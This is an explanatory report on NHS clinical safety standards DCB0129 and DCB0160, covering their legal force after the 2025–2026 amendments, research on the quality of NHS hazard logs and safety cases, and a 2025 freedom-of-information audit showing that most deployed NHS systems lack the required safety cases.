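DCB0129 and DCB0160 are information standards under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which allows the Health Secretary or NHS England to publish standards for handling information in health and social care. Bodies that exercise health and care functions must "have regard to" the current standards, according to NHS England's supporting information for the consultation. NHS England overstates this duty when it tells GP practices that compliance "is mandatory under the Act".

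An organisation with a duty to have regard to a standard must consider it properly, but may depart from it for a good reason. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* confirms that providers "were not obliged to comply if there was a justification". A hospital might well be within the law if it considered DCB0160 and decided, for stated reasons, not to write a full safety case for an appointment reminder app. It would be in breach if it never considered the standard, though according to the law firm Mills & Reeve there were no consequences under the Act for non-compliance. So even where a clause of DCB0160 uses the word "must", the statute only requires the hospital to take that clause into account.

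NHS bodies also have obligations under the provider licence, which sets conditions on organisations that provide NHS services. NHS England states that the licence requires them to comply with mandatory information standards, but does not explain how that condition applies to older standards that carry only the weaker duty under the Act.

Until February 2026, section 250 did not extend to IT suppliers, although DCB0129 is addressed to them as manufacturers. In practice, a supplier had to comply because its customers asked for the documents, or because a contract or the terms for connecting to NHS services required it. Under the Act, only hospitals had a reason to ask for the documents.

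### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Parliament has since strengthened section 250 twice. The Health and Care Act 2022 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", a change that took effect on 7 July 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 extended the section to IT suppliers from 5 February 2026. Neither amendment strengthens the duty attached to existing standards. BIVDA (2025), the trade association for diagnostics companies, told its members that the "have regard to" duty continues until the NHS revokes a standard or republishes it under the new powers.

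| Standard | Who it can cover | Their duty |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 in their 2018 versions | Bodies that exercise health and care functions | Have regard to it |
| A standard issued under the powers in force since July 2025 | Public bodies in health and social care; private providers that must register with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care | Comply, unless they have a waiver |
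| A standard issued under the powers in force since February 2026 | The same organisations and IT suppliers | Comply, unless they have a waiver |

The new definition of an IT supplier is wide. Under *Health and adult social care services*, the part of the Act that contains section 250, it covers anyone who markets, supplies or otherwise makes available information technology, free or for payment, so far as people use it or intend to use it in providing care in England. Once a standard names IT suppliers among those it applies to, it would seem to cover a company that supplies a general-purpose language model to a hospital, so far as the hospital uses or intends to use the model in providing care.

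The Health Secretary can now demand documents from anyone a standard covers, to check whether they comply. If the Health Secretary has reasonable grounds to suspect that a supplier is not complying, they can send it a notice identifying the standard, giving the grounds for suspicion, and asking it to comply and provide evidence. The supplier must have at least 28 days to respond. The Health Secretary can also publish a statement of the suspicion, after showing the supplier the text and hearing its response. A hospital might well drop a supplier after such a statement, so the threat could give suppliers some reason to comply even without a fine.

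Mills & Reeve describe a power to make regulations that fine health and care providers for breaking a standard, but it excludes public bodies, including NHS trusts. A private clinic could therefore one day be fined for a missing safety case, while an NHS hospital would be subject only to requests for documents and the terms of its licence.

The Act also permits an accreditation scheme, in which an operator would assess health IT against set criteria, some or all taken from information standards. This would be closer to having an outside body approve a product before hospitals use it than anything in the current standards. However, the scheme needs separate regulations, and HCR Law's *HealthTech regulation* (2026) reported in July that these were "nowhere in sight". The firm also found that the published list of standards looked much as it had in 2024.

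### What the focus groups wanted

NHS England expects future revisions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 to use the stronger powers, and the people it consulted in 2025 would mostly welcome that. They wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and consistently said that the existing ways of securing compliance were not enough. They asked for better tracking of who complies, clearer consequences for those who do not, and closer links with the bodies that already inspect health and care services. They also wanted lighter requirements for low-risk products, in tiers like those for medical devices.

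Some participants earn their living from the standards, so their support for keeping them is not surprising. Manufacturers also called for clearer consequences, which is more telling because they would face those consequences too. A company that pays for proper safety work is at a disadvantage if its competitors can skip it.

NHS England was more cautious in the consultation itself, asking how compliance "could be encouraged" and how oversight might improve "over time". Its list of possible support included templates, training, peer mentoring and certification of products or suppliers. NHS England has promised a report on the responses and a proposed approach to revising the standards, but appears to have published neither by early December 2026, almost three months after the consultation closed. Until it issues new versions, hospitals need only have regard to the 2018 ones.

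## What studies found inside NHS safety cases

Habli and colleagues studied the NHS safety cases that the two standards require for health software. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, 2023) studied hospitals that volunteered to write safety cases about care itself, such as how a ward prescribes medicines. In both studies, the people writing the safety cases could list dangers but rarely explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

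### Three workshops and 20 reports

In February and March 2016, NHS Digital's clinical safety team held three one-day workshops on how people carry out each stage of the standards. It invited 34 participants from health organisations, software manufacturers and NHS Digital. *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT*, a companion paper by Habli, White and colleagues, lists them as 19 clinicians, 12 engineers, two researchers and one patient representative. Groups of five discussed each topic for 20 minutes while a moderator took notes. Five safety experts from NHS Digital then reviewed the Clinical Safety Case Reports of 20 systems, including electronic prescribing, maternity care and bed management, with one reviewer for each report.

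NHS Digital had a stake in the findings. It ran the standards, chose the participants, and picked the 20 reports from those it had reviewed over the previous five years, some of which it had written. It also employed two of the main paper's five authors and three of the companion paper's four. Habli and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how people carry out the process, not in the safety argument behind it. That conclusion suits NHS Digital, and the study was unlikely to reach a different one because the researchers sorted their notes by the standards' own stages. Their criticisms of practice are more credible, since the reviewers were finding fault with reports their own team had already handled. But the paper gives almost no counts, so "the majority" of the 20 reports could mean anything from 11 to 19.

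### What was missing at each stage

Participants often found defining the scope the hardest part of the process. Most of the reports lacked a detailed description of the system and its clinical setting. Clinicians tended to write about how staff would use a system and engineers about its technical design, and the two groups understood terms such as "intended use" differently. Practice also varies from place to place, and one senior clinician remarked that 24 clinicians would give 24 different answers about electronic prescribing. The reports often lacked detail about connections to other systems too. If a team has not described how its prescribing software passes orders to the pharmacy, it may not think to ask what happens if a decimal point disappears on the way.

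Many of the hazards were either too technical or too vague. "Network unavailability" is a fault with no stated consequence for a patient. "Wrong prescription" could happen on any ward, on paper or on screen, and a reader cannot tell how bad the result would be or what would prevent it. One participant said organisations treated the work as a tick-box exercise, done at the last minute by whichever clinician had the job, with hazards "often lifted from other documents". Others blamed a lack of money.

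Clinicians and engineers also disagreed about what belonged in the log. According to the companion paper, engineers were more comfortable imagining failures that had not happened yet, while clinicians relied more on problems they had already met. Engineers would list "delay in providing care" as a hazard, but clinicians saw it as a quality issue that happens often and that staff expect to recover from. Either view could be right, depending on whether the patient is waiting for a routine appointment or for antibiotics for sepsis.

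The risk scores were based on little data. Teams could not find data from old systems or could not apply it to new ones, and one participant said that in most cases there was "no denominator for likelihood". For example, a hospital may know of three wrong insulin orders without knowing how many orders its doctors placed. Expert judgement is hard to avoid in these conditions, but teams did not explain theirs clearly. Some worked backwards, starting with an overall rating in mind and then checking it against a severity and a likelihood. Such a score cannot help a team decide whether a hazard needs more work, because the team has already decided.

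Some analysts were not worried by imprecise scores, because they used them mainly to rank hazards against each other. This is reasonable within one organisation, but not when a manufacturer and a hospital compare their assessments after an incident and find that they rated the same hazard on different scales. The estimates also took little account of who the patients were. For example, a delay in passing data between a GP and a hospital is more dangerous in an area where many people have several serious illnesses.

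Participants thought redesign was the best way to control a risk and training a weak one, but teams relied most often on training and clinicians' expertise. Some reports referred the reader to a "business process" without identifying it. Many participants worried about expecting clinicians to make up for poor design. A doctor will probably notice that a system is down or that a result is absurd, but may not notice one that is "wrong but plausible". The order for 60 units of insulin is an error of that kind. Staff also invented workarounds once a system was in use, often for good reasons, but organisations did not track or assess them, so the safety case described a way of working that staff had abandoned.

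Few organisations recorded why they had accepted the risks that remained. Most just cited the risk matrix, for example by noting that no risk was rated high. They rarely asked whether a risk was as low as reasonably practicable, and when they weighed benefits against risks, they used no figures. Participants could not agree on who decided to accept the risks. Senior managers were ultimately accountable but had little to do with the analysis, so they usually relied on the Clinical Safety Officer's advice. The standards separate approving the documents from accepting the risk, but these organisations largely treated them as one decision.

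Habli and colleagues found that organisations rarely provided enough resources for safety work and often left risk analysis until late in a project. Where resources existed, organisations typically used them to confirm that a risk was acceptable rather than to find out whether it was. Haddon-Cave had criticised the Nimrod safety case for the same fault.

The study also found strengths. Organisations widely kept hazard logs and wrote safety case reports, which covered hazards, risk estimates, controls and acceptance. The standards had given engineers and clinicians a systematic process and a common language. Clinicians led most of the analyses, usually in multidisciplinary teams, and organisations had come to see a Clinical Safety Officer's advice as necessary before approving a system. The study attributes much of the standards' benefit to clinicians' close involvement. Typical practice was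 probably worse, however, because NHS Digital had invited participants for their expertise and the study excluded systems without a safety case.

The workshops took place ten years ago, but there is little sign that practice has improved much since. Harrison, Maple and colleagues still described safety claims about digital health products as varying in quality in *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions using the digital health assessment* (2024), and in 2025 Safehand complained of inconsistent hazard logs. These are practitioners' observations rather than a repeat of the 2016 review, and Harrison was also an author of that review.

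### A software fault, a hazard and a harm

Workshop participants said that "hazard" was an unfamiliar word in the NHS, where staff talk about "risks". White, an author of both papers, examined how this affects hazard logs, using 54 hazard descriptions from logs that manufacturers and care organisations had submitted to NHS Digital over eight years. White looked for four elements in each description. The cause is whatever first goes wrong. The effect is the change this makes to the information or the work. The hazard is the resulting dangerous situation in the patient's care, and the harm is the injury or illness that follows.

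Twenty of the descriptions gave a cause, 27 gave an effect and two gave both. None gave a hazard or a harm. Even when White included two more columns of the log, the hazard's name and its potential clinical impact, only two of the 54 entries stated any harm to a patient.

One entry, for the system that patients and GPs used to book hospital appointments, was named "Certification expired" and described as "Failure to renew Provider Certificate". The impact column mentioned a potential delay in treatment, but not how the delay could harm the patient. White rewrote the entry to show how the cause could lead to harm.

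| Element | The rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | The certificate has expired |
| Effect | Nobody can book a hospital appointment |
| Hazard | The patient's care is delayed |
| Harm | The patient's condition gets worse |

A team that reads only the original description might set a reminder to renew the certificate. With the full version, the team could also ask how GPs would refer urgent patients while the system was down, and how anyone would find patients who had given up trying to book. A clinician could also estimate the severity of the harm, which is impossible from the expired certificate alone. Another entry for an expired certificate listed the impact as a delay in obtaining an NHS number. In related entries about registering births, White linked a missing number to babies missing routine screening, which might leave a condition such as cystic fibrosis undetected. The same fault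 can therefore lead to different hazards, which need separate scores and controls.

White's finding that no description contained a hazard depends on a strict definition, in which the hazard arises where a clinician treats the patient. White therefore classed the entry "Prescribing inaccurately calculates dose" as an effect. But in a small survey for the same thesis, White gave "hazard" as the correct label for "Risk calculator gives incorrect rating". By that looser definition, some of the 27 effects would also be hazards. Under either definition, almost no entry described a harm.

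All seven people who answered the survey picked the right definition of a hazard from three options, but none correctly sorted all four items into cause, control, hazard and accident. Two left that question blank, and a trained Clinical Safety Officer got two of the four right. White accepts that seven replies are very weak evidence about the NHS as a whole. Still, confusion among hospital teams is unsurprising if a specialist's own use of these terms can shift within one thesis.

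Ignorance only partly explains the confusion. The companion paper acknowledges that a software failure is strictly only a cause of a hazard in the patient's care, because software reaches patients only through clinicians. But the people who do the analysis usually have limited influence outside the software, so they list the failures they can do something about. The paper calls this a pragmatic choice and says that an analysis would ideally start from the harm a patient could suffer and work back through the whole service, as is common in aviation and nuclear power.

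### Safety cases about care

Liberati and colleagues studied hospitals that did start from the patient. The hospitals were part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme that the Health Foundation, a charity, funded between 2011 and 2016. A team at each of nine hospitals chose a clinical pathway, the series of steps in caring for a particular group of patients. One team worked on the handover between daytime and out-of-hours staff, and several worked on prescribing. The programme was the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to clinical pathways. The safety cases were voluntary and concerned care rather than software, although many pathways included software. Each team wrote for its hospital's senior leaders, and no regulator was involved. The researchers conducted 143 interviews, 15 of them with senior leaders, and analysed 13 safety cases.

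Most participants came to value the exercise. Mapping a pathway step by step showed them how their colleagues actually worked, and one discovered practices they had not noticed in years at the same hospital. The shortest document was 14 pages long and the longest was 360 with its appendices. The documents listed between five and 99 hazards or possible failures.

The teams were much better at describing hazards than at arguing that they had controlled them. None could claim unambiguously that its pathway was safe and support that claim with a strong argument. Some described what the project had done instead of how safe the pathway had become. The team that found 99 ways for its pathway to fail reported that the pathway was still unacceptably unreliable and needed radical redesign. This may have been one of the more useful documents, because the team had not assumed that the pathway was safe.

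The programme also asked each team to explain how it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable, but no team explicitly discussed whether it had. To argue this, a team has to know what else could reduce the risk, what that would cost, and whether the organisation would pay for it if the cost was reasonable. The clinical teams could improve communication between staff or clarify who was responsible for a task, but they could not increase staffing, make separate computer systems exchange data, or get patients discharged on time. A team that believes another night nurse would make handovers safer cannot claim that the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable. It also cannot show that the cost of the nurse would be grossly disproportionate, because it has no budget to weigh the cost against, so it can only report that the decision belongs to somebody else.

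Even the hospital's board could not solve some of the problems alone, because they required money or cooperation from the wider health system. Teams often fell back on training and new procedures, the same weak controls that Habli and colleagues found in safety cases for software. They also lacked specialist help. Trained safety engineers design the controls in the industries that developed these methods, but here clinicians were learning the techniques while using them.

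Some teams used the safety case to describe problems they could not solve, hoping that senior leaders would act, and one team told its board that its processes were unsafe. But an observer recorded that members of one team had not bothered to write down some changes because they knew they could not make them, so someone reading that team's safety case would not learn that these options existed. A hospital's safety case for software could have the same gap, because many of its controls also depend on having enough staff.

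### Predicted risks and past harm

Some senior leaders welcomed the safety cases they received. One said that any part of the system shown to be at risk would always become a priority, whatever the pressure on costs. Others could not see what a safety case offered beyond the hospital's existing risk register.

The harder problem was that hospitals already had a backlog of incidents that had harmed patients or nearly done so. Fixing a hazard from a safety case could delay work on those. One leader compared hospitals to a council that installs a pedestrian crossing only after somebody has died on the road. The leader was explaining how hospitals ration money when they cannot deal with every risk at once, not recommending the practice.

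A reasonable argument for putting past harm first is that an incident proves something can happen in that hospital, while a predicted risk rests on an estimated likelihood, often with very little data behind it. A new safety case may also draw attention to the wrong pathway. Boards are legally obliged to act on safety risks they know about, and some leaders feared having to spend money on a pathway with a safety case while a more dangerous one without a safety case got nothing. One leader described this as spending on "a wheel that has been made very squeaky". Another thought that writing a safety case for every pathway would not solve the problem, because there would be hundreds and nobody would read them.

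But a hospital that always prioritises hazards that have already caused harm will never address a severe one that has not, and finding such hazards is the main purpose of a safety case. Liberati and colleagues suggest that a framework for ranking risks would help, but they warn that the usual tool, the risk matrix, may be flawed. They also think leaders might have acted more readily if a regulator had been expecting a response. They could not test this because the programme had no regulator.

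### Sujan and Habli's answer

Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, responded to a national investigation of smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream and use a digital drug library. The investigators had suggested that hospitals use safety cases to show that they had dealt with the risks. Sujan and Habli argued that safety cases can work in healthcare if the health service adapts them. They added that, at least in the short term, safety cases might do most good as tools for improvement rather than as a mandatory requirement.

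The hospitals in the investigation had not understood how the pumps would change their work or connect with their other systems. A safety case would have made them treat the pump and its drug library as one system. They might then have identified the hazard that a doctor could mistake a drug's concentration, since different libraries list different concentrations. Later, they could have checked the pumps' records to see whether staff were overriding the limits more often than expected. Hospitals would get these benefits from doing the analysis, even if no regulator read it.

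Sujan and Habli's doubts about a mandatory requirement come from comparing healthcare with industries where safety cases are well established. They cite an Australian report that found five conditions for success:

- an established way of managing risks
- a legal requirement to make the case to a regulator
- a competent and independent regulator
- the involvement of the workforce
- a general duty of care on the operator

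Most health systems do not meet these conditions, so Sujan and Habli call for evidence that safety cases work, training on a much larger scale, and agreement on what level of risk is acceptable in healthcare. Agreeing on acceptable risk is especially difficult because a hospital has to treat an ageing population on a budget set by the government. Closing a ward that is too expensive to make safe, as an oil company can do with a platform, may put patients at greater risk.

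Their advice was awkward for the NHS, which already had mandatory standards. They noted that the NHS enforced these only for systems that connected directly to its national infrastructure. The two studies don't show whether voluntary or compulsory safety cases work better. The voluntary programme produced real discoveries, which its leaders were free to ignore. Organisations wrote safety cases because the standards were compulsory, but many treated parts of the work as a tick-box exercise.

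### Whether patients are safer

Neither study measured whether safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues collected opinions and reviewed documents but did not track patient outcomes. Liberati and colleagues wanted to assess the effect on safety but could not, partly because the hospitals' data were too poor.

Woodcock, Liberati and Dixon-Woods (2019), in *A mixed-methods study of challenges experienced by clinical teams in measuring improvement*, describe problems with the programme's data. The teams chose 67 measures of their own, such as the share of patients with correct medicines 24 hours after admission. Every measurement plan contained definitions that were imprecise, incomplete or hard for outsiders to follow. One team recorded the time of a diagnostic test but not the date, so nobody could tell a wait of 4 hours from one of 28. Some teams were so alarmed by the hazards they found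 that they started fixing them before measuring anything, which was good for patients but left no baseline for comparison. Two projects, both of which had set out to explore the safety case approach itself, stalled before putting any controls in place.

Evidence from elsewhere does not show whether safety cases reduce incidents. In response to a large number of reported incidents, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance in 2010 recommending that makers of infusion pumps submit safety cases, and finalised it in 2014. According to Sujan and Habli, by 2021 nobody had evaluated the guidance's effect on the rate of incidents. For oil and gas, Sujan and colleagues cite a study in Australia and New Zealand, but its finding concerns opinion rather than accidents. The study found that the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, despite shortcomings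 in how companies used them.

Healthcare may be the best place to study whether safety cases reduce harm. Nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Patients are harmed often enough to make such a comparison possible, and health researchers have experience in evaluating complicated changes. A convincing study would probably need hospitals that install the same prescribing system, count errors in the same way for months beforehand, and differ mainly in how thoroughly they do the safety case. Comparing hospitals with and without safety cases could mislead, because hospitals that staff their safety work properly may well have better-staffed pharmacies too, which could itself reduce errors.

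## How many NHS systems have the required safety cases

The studies of NHS safety cases looked only at systems that had one. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to every hospital trust, ambulance trust and integrated care board in England. They asked how many digital systems each organisation used, how many had both of the required safety cases and how many had only one. Nobody had published national figures on this before.

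By June, 204 of the 239 organisations had replied, and 178 of them gave a total number of systems. These totals added up to 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one system in one organisation, so a prescribing system that 30 trusts use counts 30 times. This is the right unit for DCB0160, because each trust has to write its own safety case. At first, 36 organisations claimed that the law exempted them from answering some or all of the questions, but 13 of them supplied at least some answers after the researchers challenged them.

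### How the percentages were calculated

Not every organisation answered every question, so each of the audit's headline percentages has its own denominator.

| Safety cases the organisation held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| The manufacturer's (DCB0129) only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Its own (DCB0160) only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

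The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, but only because they describe slightly different groups of organisations. A larger problem is that organisations gave complete answers for only 8,536 deployments, 58% of the total. Of these, the researchers counted 5,982 with neither safety case. The widely quoted figure of "more than 10,000" is an extrapolation that assumes the other 6,211 deployments were no better documented. The paper puts the extrapolated number at 10,470, although applying the 70.1% share to all 14,747 deployments gives about 10,340.

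The share with neither would fall to 41% if all 6,211 of those deployments had at least one safety case, and rise to 83% if none did. Organisations that keep their safety cases in order can usually count them, so the true share is unlikely to be near 41%. The paper's margin of error, one percentage point either way, is far too narrow because it would be right for a random sample of deployments, whereas these came from whichever organisations answered in full.

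The manufacturer of a system with "neither" safety case may still have analysed it properly, because the researchers asked only what each organisation had on record. One organisation said it did not request the manufacturer's documents when buying software, since suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record them either. The audit therefore probably overstates how many products nobody has analysed. The hospital is still at fault in these cases, because without the manufacturer's report it may not know which controls it is supposed to operate. The same applies to the 415 deployments where the hospital had written its own safety case without having the manufacturer's.

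### Why the typical organisation did better than the total

The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its systems, well above the 17.3% across all deployments. The median counts every organisation equally, while the 17.3% figure gives more weight to organisations with more systems.

Suppose one hospital has both safety cases for 5 of its 10 systems, a second for 5 of 20 and a third for 45 of 300. Their rates are 50%, 25% and 15%, so the median is 25%. Together they have both safety cases for 55 of 330 systems, or 17%, which is below the median because the third hospital has most of the systems. In the real figures too, organisations that reported more systems tended to have safety cases for a smaller share of them.

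Large trusts may buy more software than their Clinical Safety Officers can assess. Some trusts may also have reported more systems because they counted more thoroughly, including minor ones that other trusts left out. The audit data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but if the second is right, some of the better rates come from leaving out minor systems.

### What counts as a system

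Hospital and mental health trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 systems, and 21 of the 134 that gave a number reported ten or fewer. A whole trust is unlikely to use only three systems. One organisation counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records).

Oskrochi and colleagues see little reason for this confusion because they consider the definitions clear. The standards cover any product that provides electronic information for health and social care purposes, which the researchers take to include software for clerical work and purchasing. But they point out that NHS Digital later published guidance limiting the standards to technology that affects direct care in real time or close to it, a condition the original text doesn't contain. A trust that read both documents could therefore still be unsure whether the standards covered its appointment letters.

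The researchers think the true gap is wider than they measured, because trusts that counted narrowly left out systems that also need safety cases. This conclusion depends on the broad definition of which systems need one. Under the later guidance, some systems that the more thorough trusts reported would not need a safety case, and the gap would be smaller.

### Who supplied the numbers and who analysed them

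The organisations reported their own compliance, and nobody checked their answers. They had some reason to overstate it, since replies to freedom of information requests can become public. A badly organised trust could also have failed to find documents it had.

Two of the four researchers sell the kind of safety work that the survey looked for, and both declare this. Youssof Oskrochi provides paid Clinical Safety Officer services, partly through Curistica, a consultancy that his co-author Keith Grimes founded. This interest is unlikely to have affected the counts, which came from the NHS, but it may have affected the tone. The paper warns of the legal consequences "when, not if, harm occurs", although its only evidence of harm comes from earlier IT failures, not the survey. *The NHS's digital blind spot*, by Grimes and Oskrochi, uses the thalidomide scandal to argue that software needs the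 same rigour as medicines. The researchers have not released the full dataset, because the results could embarrass the organisations involved, but each organisation's reply should be available through its own disclosure log.

Ben Jeeves, who chairs a national council of Clinical Safety Officers, called the results "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. Safety officers stand to gain from more investment in their work, so better corroboration comes from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England and has no commercial interest. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026) found no national oversight or enforcement of manufacturers' or hospitals' compliance with the digital safety standards. However, HSSIB studied only prescribing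 software in acute hospitals and did not repeat the count.

### Copied and outdated safety cases

Oskrochi and colleagues also did not read any of the safety cases, so they counted each document regardless of its quality. They acknowledge that some hospitals barely adapt a template, adopt another organisation's entire safety case, or fail to update their own when the system changes. The share of deployments with a sound and current pair of safety cases could therefore be well below 17.3%.

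Two hospitals with the same prescribing system share many hazards, so the second can reasonably copy them from the first one's safety case instead of rediscovering them all. Copying the scores and controls as well is dangerous, because the second hospital may not have the weekend pharmacist that the first one's score depended on.

The standards do not define a good safety case or provide for audits of its quality. In 2026 Oskrochi and Grimes published a tool for assessing the quality of safety cases written under the two standards. Using it on a random sample of the cases that hospitals reported would show how good the safety cases behind the 17.3% figure are.

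There are signs that many would do badly. Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (2026) that the standards are the right instrument but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (Digital Health Networks, 2025) summarises a 2024 survey of safety officers, which found that shortages of money and time can lead to a "tick-box" approach aimed at meeting deadlines.

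### The dispute over old systems

Many of the missing safety cases are for systems that hospitals have used for years, some since before the standards existed. NHS staff call this backlog "legacy debt". The council that Jeeves chairs issued advice on it in October 2024, arguing that the clinical risk is probably lower where a system has run without problems for many years.

The argument has some force, because in ten years of daily use staff will have met most of the noticeable faults and reported them or learned to work around them. A new system hasn't been tested in this way. Hospitals also can't do everything at once. In Digital Health News' *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025), Jeeves said that many organisations are unlikely ever to write all the missing safety cases. He suggested giving each old system a risk score and writing full cases for the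 ones that stand out.

Oskrochi and colleagues reply that nobody knows how risky these systems are, and that a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. Staff under-report software problems and may blame the resulting harm on another part of the patient's care. A fault can also have no effect until particular circumstances trigger it, and the paper cites cases that went undiscovered for years. They add that a system installed since 2012 has almost certainly been updated, and that each update should have prompted a safety review.

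The reply is convincing for errors that look plausible on the screen, because years of use may not expose them. But it does not help a hospital with a hundred undocumented systems decide which one to assess first. Jeeves's suggestion seems sensible for that decision, as long as the risk score depends on how the system could harm a patient. A score based on the number of past incidents would rate systems as safest when nobody had noticed their faults.

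The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests. The council presented its advice as a warning to hospitals about patient safety, and recommended regular audits and a risk register that top management reviews. In August 2025, Dawson, Jeeves and Mullen wrote in *How yesterday’s systems are causing today’s clinical safety issues* that the risk from old systems was growing, partly because suppliers no longer support some of them. They added that sometimes only one person or a small group knows how a system works.

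In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked what to require of older systems. One option is to hold them to the same requirements as new ones, with more time to comply. Another is to reduce the requirements for systems that are "proven in-use". The case for the second option depends on hospitals having reliable records of how those systems have failed. HSSIB found that the NHS does not reliably capture or share safety problems with prescribing software through formal reporting, so a system may count as "proven in-use" largely because it is old.

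### Why so many are missing

The same four researchers returned to the replies in a second paper, *Unfit for the future?* (BMJ Innovations, 2026). According to BMJ Group, they analysed unpublished data on Clinical Safety Officers' hours and the comments that organisations had written alongside their figures. The second paper's totals differ slightly from the first's.

| | First paper (2025) | Second paper (2026) |
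|---|---|---|
| Organisations that replied | 204 | 211 |
| Deployments | 14,747 | 14,848 |
| Organisations that claimed an exemption | 36 | 37 |

Late replies might explain the differences, which are too small to matter. The headline shares are unchanged.

The researchers identify four causes that reinforce each other: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective processes for checking systems, and treating the safety officer's role as an add-on to another job.

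Of the organisations that replied, 163 supplied figures on their officers' hours, and EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* gives the average as the equivalent of 1.1 full-time officers. Trusts averaged 1.3 and integrated care boards 0.4. In the first paper, hospital and mental health trusts averaged 107 systems each, or roughly 80 for every full-time officer. An officer who completed one safety case every fortnight would need more than three years to finish, even without spending any time on incidents, upgrades or new purchases.

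Even these figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers did the work alongside other duties. Another 22 organisations could not say how much time their staff spent on the standards. In 11 organisations, a senior leader held the role, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director. A chief nurse can stop a purchase that a junior officer could only object to, but senior leaders also have the least time to read a hazard log.

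Training is also short. Oskrochi and colleagues say from their own experience that officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours before they qualify, much of it through online modules they complete alone. Nurses and doctors already know a great deal about how patients come to harm, but this is little time to learn how software fails, how to construct a safety argument and how to tell whether a control works. The researchers think officers also need the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase, which is harder for someone new to the subject. According to HSSIB, NHS England is planning a formal curriculum for officers and may introduce accreditation.

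A lack of system registers may matter as much as a lack of staff. The most common reason organisations gave for refusing to answer the request was the time and cost of finding the information, often because they had no central list of their clinical systems or could not easily search their records. Dawson and colleagues also report that many organisations lack even a basic inventory of their old systems. A trust without such a list cannot tell which systems need a safety case, and its officer may hear about a system only when something goes wrong.

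The comments also show that some organisations misunderstood the standards or applied them too narrowly. One said it reviewed old systems after a serious incident or when they were developed further. Another had no clinical safety process until 2022 and then applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A few refused to answer, citing exemptions meant for crime prevention or for health and safety, which the researchers take as a sign that these organisations did not know what clinical safety meant.

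These comments are weak evidence about causes because people wrote them on a form meant mainly for collecting numbers, and the researchers did no interviews to clarify the replies. Still, the officers surveyed in 2024 also complained of having too little time, poor understanding of the process and a lack of support from senior leaders. HSSIB likewise found that officers may lack resources and that trusts interpret the role differently.

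### The organisations that complied

Thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every system they used, and the largest of them had 50 systems. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that organisations with up to 50 systems, which make up more than half of their sample, can comply fully.

The example is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Eight of the thirteen organisations were integrated care boards, which typically reported about three systems each, and only five were trusts. The researchers did not check any of their safety cases, and a trust that counts its systems narrowly will find it easier to reach 100%. Even so, a trust with 50 documented systems makes it hard to argue that the standards are impossible to follow. It would be useful to know how many officers that trust employs and how long the work took.

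Sixteen organisations had no safety cases recorded for any of their systems, and nine of these were also integrated care boards. A board with three systems needs only a few documents, so its compliance probably depends on whether anyone there has taken on the job.

### A requirement that nobody monitors

No national body collects figures on compliance, so outside researchers had to use freedom of information law to find out how few safety cases hospitals held. By then the standards had been in place for more than 15 years. Oskrochi and colleagues conclude that self-regulation is failing.

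The audit clearly shows that a written requirement alone did not secure compliance. It cannot show how much monitoring would have helped, because it has no comparison group. Every organisation had the same lack of oversight, yet their compliance rates ranged from zero to 100%, so local staffing and leadership must matter too. Sujan and Habli noted in 2021 that the NHS enforced the standards for systems connecting directly to its national infrastructure, so comparing those systems with the rest may be a better test. If they had safety cases far more often, the argument for enforcement would be much stronger, but the audit did not separate the two groups.

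The audit also cannot show that the missing documents have hurt anyone. The researchers had no information about how complex or dangerous each system was, so software for ordering chemotherapy counts the same as software for booking a physiotherapy appointment. They did not collect incident reports either. A 2024 BBC investigation, described by Digital Health News, found 126 instances of serious harm, including three deaths, linked to IT problems at 31 trusts. To learn from those incidents whether safety cases prevent harm, someone would have to find out which of the systems had a safety case and whether it covered the hazard that caused the harm.

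A hospital's top management cannot sensibly accept a residual risk that nobody has described, so failing to analyse a system is a problem even if the system is safe. The legal position is less stark than the researchers suggest, because hospitals currently need only have regard to the standards.

### Proposals for a register and for inspection

Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database, preferably public, of every manufacturer's Clinical Safety Case Report. They also want hospitals to be able to share their own assessments and warn each other quickly about incidents. With a database, hospitals would not each have to request the same document, and they could see which manufacturers had not written one. If it were public, independent engineers and rival companies could look for hazards that the manufacturer had missed. But manufacturers might then write more cautiously, since a frank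 hazard log could help a competitor or a claimant's lawyer. Sharing hospitals' assessments would also make them easier to copy.

The researchers propose inspection by the Care Quality Commission, which already inspects hospitals and other care providers, because a database would not make anyone read the reports. They would also add compliance with the standards to the patient safety assessment in the NHS Oversight Framework.

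HSSIB has recommended more narrowly that the Commission's new assessment frameworks cover continuing compliance with DCB0160 for prescribing software. Prescribing software is a sensible place to start, because most people admitted to hospital receive medicines and most acute trusts already have such software. HSSIB also recommends that NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care develop expert-led external assurance for the information standards that apply to this software. Manufacturers that want a place on an NHS purchasing framework currently assess their own compliance, and hospitals have to judge whether those assessments are correct.

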